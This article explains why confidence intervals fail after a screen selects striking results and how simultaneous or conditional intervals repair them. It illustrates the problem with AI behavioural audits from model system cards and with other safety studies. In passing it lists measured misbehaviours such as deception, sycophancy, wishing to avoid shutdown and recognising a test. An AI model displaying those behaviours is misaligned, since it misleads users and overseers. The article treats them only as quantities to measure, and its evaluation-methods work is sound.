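# Confidence Intervals After Screening Many Safety Behaviours: Why Selected Intervals Fail and When Simultaneous Bands Repair Them

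## What a safety screen measures and what gets reported

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance may have moved it. If a study were repeated many times, 95% of the usual intervals would contain the true value. That rate holds when the researcher would have reported the interval whatever the results were. It can fail when the researcher estimates many quantities and reports intervals only for those that stand out. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the mid-twentieth century, under the names multiple comparisons and, more recently, selective inference.

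The same problem arises in safety testing of AI models. Before releasing a language model, a developer scores it on dozens or sometimes thousands of behaviours, such as deceiving users, helping with fraud, flattering, and refusing harmless requests, and compares it with an earlier model. A *screen* is a test that estimates many effects together and picks out some of them for attention. One way to repair its intervals is to use a *simultaneous band*, which gives each behaviour an interval wide enough that, with the stated probability, all the intervals contain their true values. When behaviours far outnumber test scenarios, whether the band achieves that probability depends on what the screen measured and how many results it could have produced.

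### Effects, standard errors and coverage

To measure a single behaviour such as sycophancy, which is praise or agreement that a user has not earned, an evaluator runs an old and a new model through the same 100 scenarios, and a judge scores every response. For each scenario, the evaluator subtracts the old model's score from the new model's. The *behaviour effect* is the average of that difference over all the scenarios the evaluator might have drawn from the same source. This average is fixed but unobserved, so the evaluator estimates it with the mean of the 100 differences, which would change with another 100 scenarios or another run of the models.

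The *standard error* measures how much the estimate would vary across repetitions of the evaluation. For n independent scenarios, it equals s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the individual differences. If s is 1 point and n is 100, the standard error is 0.1 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many scenarios.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. The multiplier 1.96, called the *critical value*, comes from the normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. An estimate of 0.25 with a standard error of 0.1 gives an interval from 0.054 to 0.446. Because this interval excludes zero, researchers call the effect significant at the 5% level.

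*Coverage* is the share of repeated evaluations in which the interval contains the true value. It is a property of the method for computing intervals, not of any single interval. The range from 0.054 to 0.446 either contains the true effect or does not, and the evaluator cannot tell which. A *marginal interval* is one that the evaluator computes for one behaviour without accounting for any others. Nearly every error bar in a safety report appears to be a marginal interval.

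### Three layouts of the data

Two numbers describe a screen. The evaluation sample size, n, is the number of independent units used to compute the estimates. The number of behaviours, p, includes every effect the screen could have reported, even those left out of the charts. What counts as a unit or an effect depends on how the evaluator arranged the data.

In a *shared-scenario* layout, every scenario yields a score on every behaviour. The clearest case is the automated behavioural audit that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, runs before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a technical report on how the company tested that model, describes the audit. The audit starts from about 1,150 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. An investigator model turns each description into a live session with the tested model by writing the system prompt,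 playing the user and inventing tool results, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on several dozen dimensions. Two investigators, Mythos Preview itself and a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced guardrails, each went through the list, producing about 2,300 sessions for each model tested. Anthropic defines 41 metrics in the audit section, from cooperation with fraud to warmth, and reports some more from the same sessions in its chapter on model welfare, so p is at least 41.

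The audit has since grown. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios, with 60 metrics. The judge scores almost every transcript on every metric, so a session about personal finance also receives a score for harmful sexual content. It skips metrics that cannot apply, such as susceptibility to injected text in a session where the investigator injected none. Average scores therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic treats them as useful mainly for comparing models.

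The safe choice for n is the number of scenarios, which is about 1,150 in the April card and about 2,100 in the September one. The April audit has 2,300 sessions, two for each scenario, but both sessions share the scenario's plot, temptations and difficulty, so if the new model does unusually badly in one, it will tend to do badly in the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two and σ² is the variance of a single session's result, the variance of the overall mean is σ²(1 + ρ)/2,300. The 2,300 sessions therefore hold as much information as 2,300/(1 + ρ) independent ones. That is 2,300 when ρ is 0, about 1,530 when ρ is 0.5, and 1,150 when ρ is 1, because the second session then repeats the first. An analyst who ignored a correlation of 0.5 would report standard errors about 18% too small, and the nominal 95% intervals would cover about 89% of the time. One of the audit's own metrics,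 behaviour consistency, measures how similar a model's conduct is across re-runs of the same or similar scenarios, and a second session adds little for a model that scores well on it. A second session makes each scenario's result less noisy but does not count as another unit.

A *separate-prompt* layout gives each behaviour its own set of questions. The best-known early example is Ethan Perez and colleagues' *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), which used language models to write the questions for 154 datasets. Each dataset targets one behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's stated politics or expressing a wish to avoid being shut down. Here p is 154, and there is no single n because each behaviour has its own sample. The models in that work are long out of date, but the layout remains common. A system card as a whole follows it, since each chapter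 has its own test. The September card, for example, includes MASK, which uses 904 prompts to measure how often a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure. When the result is a rate r, the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n), so an honesty rate near 90% on 904 prompts would have an interval of about ±2 percentage points.

When behaviours share scenarios, the chance errors in their estimates are linked, because one odd scenario can move 40 estimates at once. With separate prompts, an unlucky draw of questions about shutdown does not affect the estimate for political flattery. Shared scenarios also make it easier to add a behaviour, which takes one more item in the judge's instructions rather than a new set of questions, so p can grow much faster than n.

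Automatic methods increase p further by finding the behaviours themselves. A *sparse autoencoder* is a neural network that re-expresses the numerical representation of a text as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Many of the features match ideas a person would recognise. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a table of features on which one model's responses differ from another's. For instance, Grok-4 asks for more context more often than GPT-5 does (a difference of +45.6), and GPT-OSS-120B lays out information in tables more often than a Qwen model does (+38.1). The table gives the size of each difference but no intervals. Every feature in the autoencoder was a candidate for the table, so p includes all of them.

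The *regression* layout turns the question round. It has one outcome and many possible explanations for it, such as features of the prompt. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, present a method of this kind under the name HypotheSAEs. They start with N texts, each paired with an outcome y, and represent each text by an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts the embeddings into a table Z with N rows and M columns, one column per feature. To find the features that predict the outcome, they fit a *lasso*, a regression that chooses the coefficients β to make

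(1/N) ‖y − Zβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

as small as possible. The first term is the prediction error. The second is the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients multiplied by λ, a number that sets the price of using a feature. At a high enough price, most coefficients become exactly zero, and the features with non-zero coefficients are the selection. A language model then puts each surviving feature into words, and the result is a hypothesis that the analyst can test on texts held out from the selecting.

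Movva and colleagues applied the method to headlines and reader engagement, to speeches in Congress and the speaker's party, and to restaurant reviews and ratings. Of 60 hypotheses, 45 were significant, against at most 24 for the methods they compared it with. The method could easily be applied to safety too, with prompts as the texts and whether the model complied with a harmful request as the outcome. Then n would be the number of prompts, and p would be M, the number of features that entered the regression, not the few it selected. With a few hundred prompts and several thousand features, p would be far larger than n. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) argues that hypotheses generated on this scale need to be tested on the same scale.

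In a regression, a feature's coefficient is the change in the outcome associated with that feature while the other features in the model stay fixed, so its meaning depends on which other features are included. Movva and colleagues also use a simpler quantity, the *separation score*, which is the absolute difference in average outcome between texts that contain a concept and texts that do not. Apart from the lost sign, this is an ordinary behaviour effect, a difference between two conditions.

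### What evaluators publish

In both audits, Anthropic shows all the metrics it defines. It describes the April charts as covering its full set of alignment-related metrics, and the September charts show all 60, group by group. When an evaluator publishes every result, on average 95% of the marginal intervals in the whole set contain the true value, provided the standard errors are right. But a reader who remembers only the striking bars has selected among the results, and the 95% no longer applies to those bars.

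Some of this selection happens in the summaries. In the executive summary of the September card, Anthropic reports a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour compared with Claude Opus 5, then names two metrics that got worse (cooperation with misuse and acceptance of unverifiable authorisation) and three that improved, so the summary covers six of the 60 metrics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later the same month, has a similar summary of multi-turn safety tests, which names biological weapons as a category that improved, and surveillance and influence operations as categories that regressed. This selection isn't improper, since a summary has to leave some results out. But these categories were included because their estimates changed, and estimates can change partly by chance.

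Anthropic reports some results only in part. When it re-ran the September audit with its deployment safeguards switched on, using about 720 sessions per model, it published a subset of the metrics without saying how it chose them. In April it also compared Mythos Preview with other developers' models on six major metrics, using Petri 2.0, its open-source auditing tool, and 362 sessions per model. Choosing which metrics to report harms their intervals only if the choice is made after seeing the scores, and a reader of the card cannot always tell when it was made. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic's incomplete disclosure of results in the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 leaves it unclear how often the model treated the audit as a test.

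Anthropic labels the error bars on the audit charts "95% CI" but does not explain in either audit section how it computed them. It might have counted sessions or scenarios, and the arithmetic above shows that the choice matters. Anthropic does say it used the Wilson interval for another test in the April card, which replayed coding sessions up to the point just before a destructive action. The Wilson interval is a standard method for rates that works better than the 1.96 rule when a rate is close to 0 or 1.

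Each bar in the audit charts also shows one model's average score, but readers usually want the difference between two models. If both averages have a standard error of 0.1 and their errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 0.14. If the two models faced the same scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.1, and at a correlation of 0.8 it is about 0.06. Two error bars can therefore overlap even when the paired difference is clearly different from zero. A chart of the differences, each with its own interval, would let readers see this directly.

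Neither audit section mentions any adjustment for *multiplicity*, the fact that making more comparisons makes it more likely that some will show a difference by chance. If a new model were truly identical to its predecessor on all 60 metrics, marginal 95% intervals for the differences would still exclude zero on about three of them. Anthropic compares Mythos 5.1 with three earlier models, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5, which raises the number of comparisons to 180 and the expected number of false alarms to nine. Elsewhere, in a test of whether models disclose that they copied a leaked answer, Anthropic notes that several of the differences are not statistically significant because the sample is small. In the audit section, though, it writes that Mythos 5.1 hallucinates inputs "significantly less" than its predecessors but names no test, so a reader cannot tell whether it means statistical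 significance.

This is fairly full reporting by the standards of the research literature. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks for language models. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles, published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, to 2,189. A language model and then 29 expert reviewers reduced these to 445 papers that each introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. Only 16.0% of the 445 used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Coding the papers required judgement, and on the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement across all the categorical questions was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Even with a generous allowance for error, most papers reported no interval. The share that corrected for multiplicity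 cannot exceed the share that used some statistical method, so it is 16% at most and probably far lower. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in model evaluation, repeats the figure but fairly cautions that it does not make every reported difference noise. A large gap on a large benchmark may well be real even without an error bar. Small gaps are the problem, and safety comparisons between successive models contain many of them.

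Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. The formula for the standard error assumes random draws from some population. Anthropic's scenarios are largely handwritten, so they are not random draws either. An interval computed from them shows roughly how much the result would change if the same people wrote another list in the same way. Even after correction for selection, it does not measure how often a behaviour occurs among real users.

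### A running example

We can see what selection does to intervals in a hypothetical screen where the true effects are known. Suppose an evaluator compares two models on 1,000 behaviours, using the same 100 scenarios for both. A judge scores every response on every behaviour, so this is the shared-scenario layout with n = 100 and p = 1,000. For each behaviour, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1, so every standard error is 0.1. The true effect is 0 on 950 behaviours, where the models do not differ, and 0.2 on the other 50.

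An effect of 0.2 is two standard errors, so a screen will often detect it but will also often miss it. It is also a realistic size. In the September card, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 grades bad transcripts 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when it attributes them to another Claude.

The example also assumes that errors are normal and independent across behaviours. Independence is the less realistic assumption, because metrics in a real audit overlap. For example, Anthropic describes its "misaligned behaviour" metric as a catch-all that includes cooperation with misuse, which also has its own metric. But assuming independence keeps the arithmetic simple and does not change the average number of intervals that miss.

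Each marginal interval in the example extends 0.196 on either side of its estimate. In a typical run, about 950 of the 1,000 intervals contain their true effects and about 50 miss them. The number of misses falls between 36 and 64 in roughly 95% of runs. If the errors were correlated, the average would still be 50, but the number of misses would vary more from run to run. On average, 47.5 of the misses fall among the 950 behaviours where the models do not differ, and 2.5 among the 50 where they do. An evaluator who publishes all 1,000 intervals can therefore correctly call them 95% intervals.

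## Why intervals for significant behaviours miss the true effect

Few evaluators would publish 1,000 intervals. Suppose the one in the running example reports only the behaviours whose intervals exclude zero, which are those with an estimate more than 0.196 (1.96 standard errors) from zero in either direction. The evaluator computes these intervals exactly as before, yet they no longer contain the true effect 95% of the time. The argument runs as follows:

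1. A 95% interval contains the true effect in 95% of all repetitions of the evaluation.
2. The evaluator reports a behaviour only in those repetitions where its estimate is large.
3. An estimate is the true effect plus a chance error, so repetitions with large estimates are disproportionately ones where the error pointed away from zero.
4. An interval misses when the error is large. Coverage among the reported repetitions therefore differs from 95%, and for small effects it is lower.

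Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, showed that intervals lose their assumed coverage when researchers choose what to report after seeing the data.

The *significance filter* is the practice of focusing only on significant results. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, Van Zwet and Cator (2020) quote the statistician Ronald Fisher, who in 1926 preferred to "ignore entirely all results which fail to reach" the 5% level. They also plot more than a million results from medical papers published between 1976 and 2019, in which estimates within two standard errors of zero are scarce.

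Research on language models also uses the filter, sometimes in a mild form. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models credit a person's success to ability or to luck depending on identity. It groups scores by identity, scenario and outcome, and tests each group against zero. With 27 nationalities, races and religions, two genders, ten scenarios and two outcomes, there would be 1,080 tests per model. The paper's charts mark significant results with stars, so a reader who looks only at the starred results is applying the filter.

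### Coverage by size of effect

We can calculate the new coverage from the normal distribution. In units of standard errors, the estimate is θ + Z, where θ is the true effect, which we can take as zero or positive, and Z is a chance error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator reports the behaviour if θ + Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The interval misses θ if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

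Consider true effects between 0 and 3.92. If Z is above 1.96, the estimate must be above 1.96 as well, so the evaluator reports every miss of this kind. Such misses have probability 0.025. If Z is below −1.96, the error has pulled the estimate down, usually into the range that the evaluator leaves out. The evaluator reports it only if the error is so large that the estimate falls below −1.96 and has the wrong sign. This has probability Φ(−1.96 − θ), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The share of reported intervals that miss is then

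[0.025 + Φ(−1.96 − θ)] / [Φ(θ − 1.96) + Φ(−1.96 − θ)].

The denominator is the probability that the evaluator reports the behaviour, which for a real effect is the *power* of the test. If we ignore the wrong-sign term, which is tiny unless θ is close to zero, the miss rate is 2.5% divided by the power. The miss rate is therefore the nominal 5% at 50% power, and about three times that at 17% power.

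| True effect, in standard errors | Chance of being reported | Coverage when reported | Average reported size ÷ true size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | not defined |
| 0.5 | 8% | 60% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 17% | 84% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 52% | 95% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 85% | 97% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 95% | 1.0 |

When the true effect is zero, no reported interval covers it, because the evaluator reports the behaviour only if its interval excludes zero. When the true effect is three standard errors, coverage rises above 95% because the filter removes every interval that lies entirely below the true effect and keeps those that lie entirely above it. The remaining misses make up 2.5% of all repetitions, and the evaluator reports 85% of repetitions, so about 3% of reported intervals miss. At five standard errors, the evaluator reports nearly every repetition, and coverage returns to 95%.

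Van Zwet and Cator proved that coverage after filtering for significance is always below 95% when the true effect is smaller than 1.96 standard errors, and that it exceeds 95% just above that point. They also proved that if true effects in a field, measured in standard errors, become steadily rarer as they get larger, then average coverage among the significant results is below the nominal rate. To check this condition, they collected 732 results from 51 medical articles, taken from before the researchers had done any filtering, and found that small values were the most common. Comparisons between successive versions of a model probably look similar, since most behaviours change little from one version to the next.

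An evaluator can move a real effect down the table by running more scenarios. With a standard deviation of 1, an effect of 0.1 points is one standard error in a test with 100 scenarios, two with 400 and three with 900, so coverage rises from 84% to 95% and then 97%. More scenarios don't help if the behaviour did not change. Its effect stays at zero standard errors, so the evaluator still reports it 5% of the time, and all of those intervals miss the true effect of zero.

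### How much reported effects exaggerate

The filter also biases the estimates. In standard errors, the average amount by which the size of a reported estimate exceeds the true effect is

[φ(1.96 − θ) + φ(1.96 + θ) − 2θ(1 − Φ(1.96 + θ))] / power,

where φ is the height of the normal curve. For a true effect of one standard error, this is 0.254/0.170, or about 1.49. The average reported size is therefore 2.49 standard errors, about two and a half times the truth. It could hardly be much closer, because the evaluator reports nothing smaller than 1.96.

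Significant estimates tend to exaggerate the true effect, a problem known as the *winner's curse*. Van Zwet and Cator proved that the exaggeration shrinks as power rises and grows as the cut-off for reporting becomes stricter. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020), which studies clinical trials, puts the average exaggeration at a factor of about 2.9 when the power is 13%. For trials that only just reach significance, it estimates a median factor of about 1.7. The second figure depends on how large the true effects in clinical trials tend to be, so it does not carry over directly to safety screens. Any particular significant estimate may well be close to the correct size, as *A reckless guide to P-values* (2019) points out.

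One remedy is to *shrink* the estimates, or pull them towards zero. If true effects follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, an estimate b with standard error se shrinks to τ²b/(τ² + se²). Van Zwet and Cator proved that the bias of the shrunken estimate disappears as the cut-off rises, while that of the ordinary estimate grows. The proof assumes that the analyst has the right distribution of true effects. A developer who has audited many earlier models could estimate that distribution from past results, but for a new metric the estimate would be closer to a guess.

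### The running example after selection

In an average run, 47.5 unchanged behaviours have intervals that exclude their true effect of zero, so all of them pass the filter. Of the 50 real effects, each two standard errors in size, 51.6% pass, or about 26. The evaluator therefore reports about 73 behaviours.

About 1.3 of the 26 intervals for the real effects also miss, which brings the total to nearly 49 misses among the 73 reported intervals. The intervals that the evaluator labelled 95% therefore cover the true effect about a third of the time.

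The reported effects are also too large. Estimates for the 26 real effects average about 0.28, when the true effect is 0.2, and estimates for the unchanged behaviours average 0.23 in size. Across all the reported behaviours, the estimates average 0.25 in size, while the true effects average 0.07.

Almost all the intervals in the screen that miss the true effect are for behaviours included in the report. Only about 1.3 of the misses are among the 927 behaviours that the evaluator left out, whose intervals cover the true effect 99.9% of the time.

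A larger sample helps less than one might expect. With 400 scenarios instead of 100, the real effects would be four standard errors from zero and 49 of the 50 would pass, but the 47.5 false alarms would remain. Just over half of the reported intervals would still miss the true effect. The proportion of unchanged behaviours in the screen matters more here than the precision of each estimate.

### When the evaluator reports only the largest estimate

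Selection can happen without a significance threshold. An evaluator who reports the behaviour that changed most has chosen it for its large estimate, which probably contains a large error. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) used a simulation to measure how this selection affects intervals in *Inference conditional on selection*, a review of methods for this problem. Each dataset had 100 candidates with independent normal estimates, all with a standard error of 1. The true effect was 0 for 99 of them and either 0 (no signal), 3.5 (medium) or 7 (strong) for the other. The simulation picked the largest estimate in each dataset and put an ordinary 90% interval around it, extending 1.645 standard errors each way.

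Across 2,000 simulated datasets at each signal strength, the interval contained the chosen candidate's true effect 0.85% of the time with no signal, 77.9% with a medium signal and 88.8% with a strong one. With no signal, the true effect is zero, and the interval contains it only if the largest of the 100 estimates is below 1.645. Each estimate has a 95% chance of being below that, so the chance that all 100 are is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, which agrees with the simulated 0.85% to within sampling error.

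With a medium signal, the candidate with the real effect usually has the largest estimate, but sometimes one of the 99 others has a larger one by chance. With a strong signal this almost never happens, so the evaluator would report the same candidate in nearly every repetition, and selection changes little. Neufeld and colleagues found a similar pattern when an algorithm made the selection in more complicated ways. When it split the data into groups with different averages and chose the higher group, coverage was 36%, 89% and 91% at the three signal strengths. When it first clustered the observations and then compared the clusters, coverage was 37%, 86% and 91%.

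### "Each interval is still valid on its own terms"

The 95% interval for a single behaviour, such as sycophancy, is calculated the same way whether the screen includes 999 other behaviours or none. Across all repetitions, whether or not the result is significant, the interval still contains the true effect 95% of the time.

A 95% interval covers the true effect in 95% of all repetitions of a screen, but readers see only the repetitions in which the result was significant. Suppose the true effect on sycophancy is one standard error and the screen is repeated 10,000 times. The interval covers the effect in 9,500 repetitions. The evaluator reports sycophancy in about 1,700, and the interval covers the effect in about 1,435 of those, or 84%. In the 8,300 unreported repetitions, it covers the effect 97% of the time.

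Within a single screen, too much coverage for some behaviours likewise offsets too little for others. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) describes how marginal intervals reach their average coverage by covering too rarely for the most extreme estimates and too often for the less extreme ones. *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (2022) calls correct average coverage over a complete report a weaker criterion than correct coverage for each parameter.

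The objection does hold for a reader who chose a behaviour before seeing any scores. Someone who had decided to look up sycophancy, and would have read its interval whatever it showed, can rely on the stated 95% coverage. Publishing every metric, as Anthropic does in its audit charts, lets readers do this.

### "Strong effects need no correction"

The filter does little harm to an interval when the true effect is three or more standard errors from zero. Neufeld and colleagues make this point about their strong-signal case, and the table above is consistent with it.

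The evaluator sees only the estimate, not the true effect. In the running example, about 10.5 behaviours per run have estimates at least three standard errors from zero, which would usually count as strong evidence of an effect. Of these, 2.6 have no true effect, and the rest have a true effect of only two standard errors (0.2). Ordinary intervals for this group contain the true effect 64% of the time. Intervals around the largest estimates do worst. Any estimate above 0.396 has an interval that lies entirely above 0.2, so it is certain to miss the true effect.

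That last result depends on the example having no effects larger than 0.2. If some behaviours in a screen had shifted by 0.6, many of the largest estimates would belong to them, and their intervals would be nearly right. So whether to trust a large estimate depends on how common large true effects are in the screen, which evaluators seldom know beforehand. Even when one real effect is strong, the interval can fail if the evaluator picks the wrong candidate. When Neufeld and colleagues set the one real effect at four standard errors, the ordinary 90% interval covered 93.6% of the time if the real candidate had the largest estimate, and never if another candidate did.

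If an estimate is ten standard errors from zero, chance cannot plausibly account for much of it, and adjusting for selection would barely change the conclusion. Large audits do produce some estimates like this. Estimates between about two and four standard errors from zero need care, and small changes between successive models are likely to fall in that range.

### "The p-values were already corrected"

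Many studies adjust for multiplicity, usually by correcting their p-values. A *p-value* is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true effect were zero. Two common corrections begin by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest.

The *Holm* procedure compares the smallest of p p-values with 0.05/p, the next with 0.05/(p − 1), and so on, and stops at the first that is too large. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05k/p, and passes the k behaviours with the smallest p-values. It aims to keep the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the behaviours that pass, at or below 5%.

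Both procedures produce a list of behaviours without changing any estimate or interval. If the evaluator then reports ordinary intervals for the listed behaviours, those intervals have passed a stricter filter than the 1.96 rule, and van Zwet and Cator proved that a stricter filter leads to more exaggeration.

In the running example, which has 1,000 behaviours, Holm's correction first compares the smallest p-value with 0.00005. An estimate needs to be about 0.406, or 4.06 standard errors, to reach that threshold. About one behaviour passes per run, and on average 95% of those that pass have a real effect, so the list is good. But the ordinary interval for an estimate of 0.406 starts at 0.210, and larger estimates have intervals that start higher still. The true effect is 0.2 or 0, so every ordinary interval reported after the correction misses it. The average estimate for a real effect that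 passes is about 0.44, more than twice the truth, compared with 0.28 without the correction.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does little better here, because so few behaviours pass that its cut-off stays high. If two pass, the cut-off is 3.89 standard errors, and only an estimate between 0.389 and 0.396 would have an interval that contains 0.2. The classical theory of tests does not count a significant result as an error if the effect is real, even when the interval misses its true size. *A reckless guide to P-values* makes this point about simulated results that exaggerate the effect by as much as 550%.

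Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) provide an example from safety research in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They compared novices who had access to language models with novices who had only the internet, on tasks relevant to biological weapons. Besides accuracy, they estimated the effect of access on 22 features of the participants' responses, such as length, clarity and expressed frustration. An appendix table gives a Benjamini–Hochberg-adjusted p-value and a 95% interval for each feature, and 15 of the 22 effects are significant after adjustment. The researchers computed the intervals from 2,000 simulated draws of the fitted model and did not adjust them.

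The full table gives all 22 intervals, but the main text gives intervals for only seven of the features, all of which passed. For two that did not pass, independent explanation and independent research, the main text gives only the p-values.

Selection affects some estimates much more than others. Access to language models increased step-by-step lists by 22.3 percentage points, with an interval from 18.5 to 26.0. That estimate is nearly 12 standard errors from zero, so no correction would change it much. Expressions of gratitude rose by 45.0 points, with an interval from 4.2 to 78.6 and an adjusted p-value of 0.039. This estimate has a standard error of about 19 points, so it is only about 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the true increase were 19 points, a test at the 5% level would detect it about one time in six, and the significant estimates would average about 47 points. The published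 45 is therefore consistent with a true effect of 45, but also with a true effect of 19 that happened to pass the significance test.

Other studies that use the same correction carry this risk to different degrees. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' choices respond to 100 series of statements, each running from a less to a more desirable version of an outcome. They used Benjamini–Hochberg to decide which series showed a response and reported the share that passed, about 95% across 16 model configurations. The procedure is designed for this kind of count. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), a study of sycophancy, applied the procedure to 18 experiments on the internal workings of models, and 14 remained significant. That supports the claim that those interventions had an effect, but does not establish how large each effect was.

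The filter is strongest in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), which examines bias in models' responses to different users. Its comparison of word use reports only the terms that remain significant after correction. This selection makes the reported associations too strong on average, and readers cannot judge how much selection took place because they never see the terms that failed.

A corrected list has matching intervals, but they are wider than the ordinary ones. Benjamini and colleagues constructed them to limit the *false coverage rate*, the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true effect. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) explains that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the most lenient one that guarantees the widened interval for every behaviour it selects excludes zero. An evaluator who has run the procedure could compute these intervals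 from the same estimates and standard errors, without testing the model further.

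## Which guarantee a reported interval should carry

Statisticians have proposed three guarantees for intervals reported after selection: simultaneous coverage, conditional coverage, and a limit on the false coverage rate. They count different errors over different repetitions of the screen, so an interval can meet one and badly fail another.

### Definitions and how they are related

Suppose an evaluator screens p behaviours, estimating an effect θᵢ and computing an interval Cᵢ for each. Let S be the set of behaviours the evaluator reports, |S| the number of them, and α the error rate the evaluator accepts, such as 5%.

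*Simultaneous coverage* requires that

P(θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ for every i from 1 to p) ≥ 1 − α.

A repetition of the screen fails this test if any interval misses its true value, no matter how many miss or whether the evaluator reports them.

*Conditional coverage* requires that, for every list s that could occur and every behaviour i on it,

P(θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ | S = s) ≥ 1 − α.

To check this, one would repeat the screen many times, keep only the repetitions that produced exactly the list s, and count how often the interval for behaviour i contained the true effect.

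If V is the number of reported intervals that miss, limiting the *false coverage rate* to α means that the expected share of misses satisfies

E[V / max(|S|, 1)] ≤ α.

The maximum in the denominator makes the share zero when the evaluator reports nothing. When the evaluator always reports exactly one behaviour, the false coverage rate is the chance that the behaviour's interval misses the true value.

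Simultaneous coverage keeps the false coverage rate at or below α, however the evaluator chose the list. The share of listed intervals that miss is zero when no interval in the screen misses and at most one otherwise, so its average cannot exceed the probability that at least one interval in the screen misses, which is at most α. Conditional coverage gives the same bound, because for any given list the expected share of misses is the average of its members' miss probabilities, each of which is at most α.

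The reverse does not hold, as *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) notes for simultaneous coverage. If 73 reported intervals each miss 5% of the time, independently, a run contains about 3.7 misses on average, and all 73 intervals are right in only 2.4% of runs. This example also shows that conditional coverage does not imply simultaneous coverage, and a simulation described below shows that simultaneous coverage does not imply conditional coverage either.

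Some methods condition on less than the whole list, requiring only that the interval for behaviour i cover its effect 95% of the time when i is on the list, whatever else is on it. Jelle Goeman and Aldo Solari show in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* that this weaker condition does not limit the false coverage rate. In their example, a lasso chooses between two predictors with a correlation of 0.95, and the analyst computes 90% intervals of this kind. The lasso kept both predictors in 88% of runs, and each interval then covered its coefficient 93.6% of the time. When it kept only one, the interval covered 38.8% of the time. Across all the runs in which a given predictor was kept, its interval covered 90% of the time, as intended. But the false coverage rate is the average share of reported intervals that miss, so a miss counts twice as much when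 only one interval is reported. Because coverage was poor in those runs, the rate was 13.1% instead of 10%.

### Conditioning on selection

To build an interval with conditional coverage, the analyst works out how the estimate is distributed among the repetitions in which the evaluator would have reported it. In the running example, whether a behaviour passes depends only on its own estimate, and the errors are independent, so conditioning on the whole list is equivalent to conditioning on this behaviour having passed.

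Let x be the estimate in standard errors, and suppose it is above 1.96. If the true effect is θ, the chance that a reported estimate is x or lower is

F(x; θ) = [Φ(−1.96 − θ) + Φ(x − θ) − Φ(1.96 − θ)] / [Φ(−1.96 − θ) + Φ(θ − 1.96)].

The denominator is the chance that an estimate is reported. The numerator is the chance that it falls below −1.96 or between 1.96 and x. The resulting distribution is a *truncated normal*, a normal curve with the middle cut out and the remaining area rescaled to one.

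Among reported repetitions, F(x; θ) computed at the true θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it lies between 0.025 and 0.975 in 95% of them. The conditional interval consists of every θ for which F(x; θ) is in that range. Because F decreases as θ increases, a computer can find the two endpoints by trial and error.

For an estimate of 2.1 standard errors, the conditional interval runs from about −0.7 to 3.4, while the ordinary one runs from 0.1 to 4.1. The lower endpoint is −0.69 because, at that true effect, the evaluator would report the behaviour 10.6% of the time and get an estimate of 2.1 or more 0.26% of the time, which is 2.5% of the reported estimates. The upper endpoint is 3.36 because, at that true effect, the evaluator would report the behaviour 92% of the time, and 2.5% of the reported estimates would be 2.1 or lower. In the units of the running example, an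 estimate of 0.21 points has a conditional interval from −0.07 to 0.34.

| Estimate, in standard errors | Ordinary 95% interval | Conditional 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.14 to 4.06 | −0.69 to 3.36 |
| 3 | 1.04 to 4.96 | −0.02 to 4.94 |
| 4 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 1.65 to 5.96 |
| 5 | 3.04 to 6.96 | 2.97 to 6.96 |

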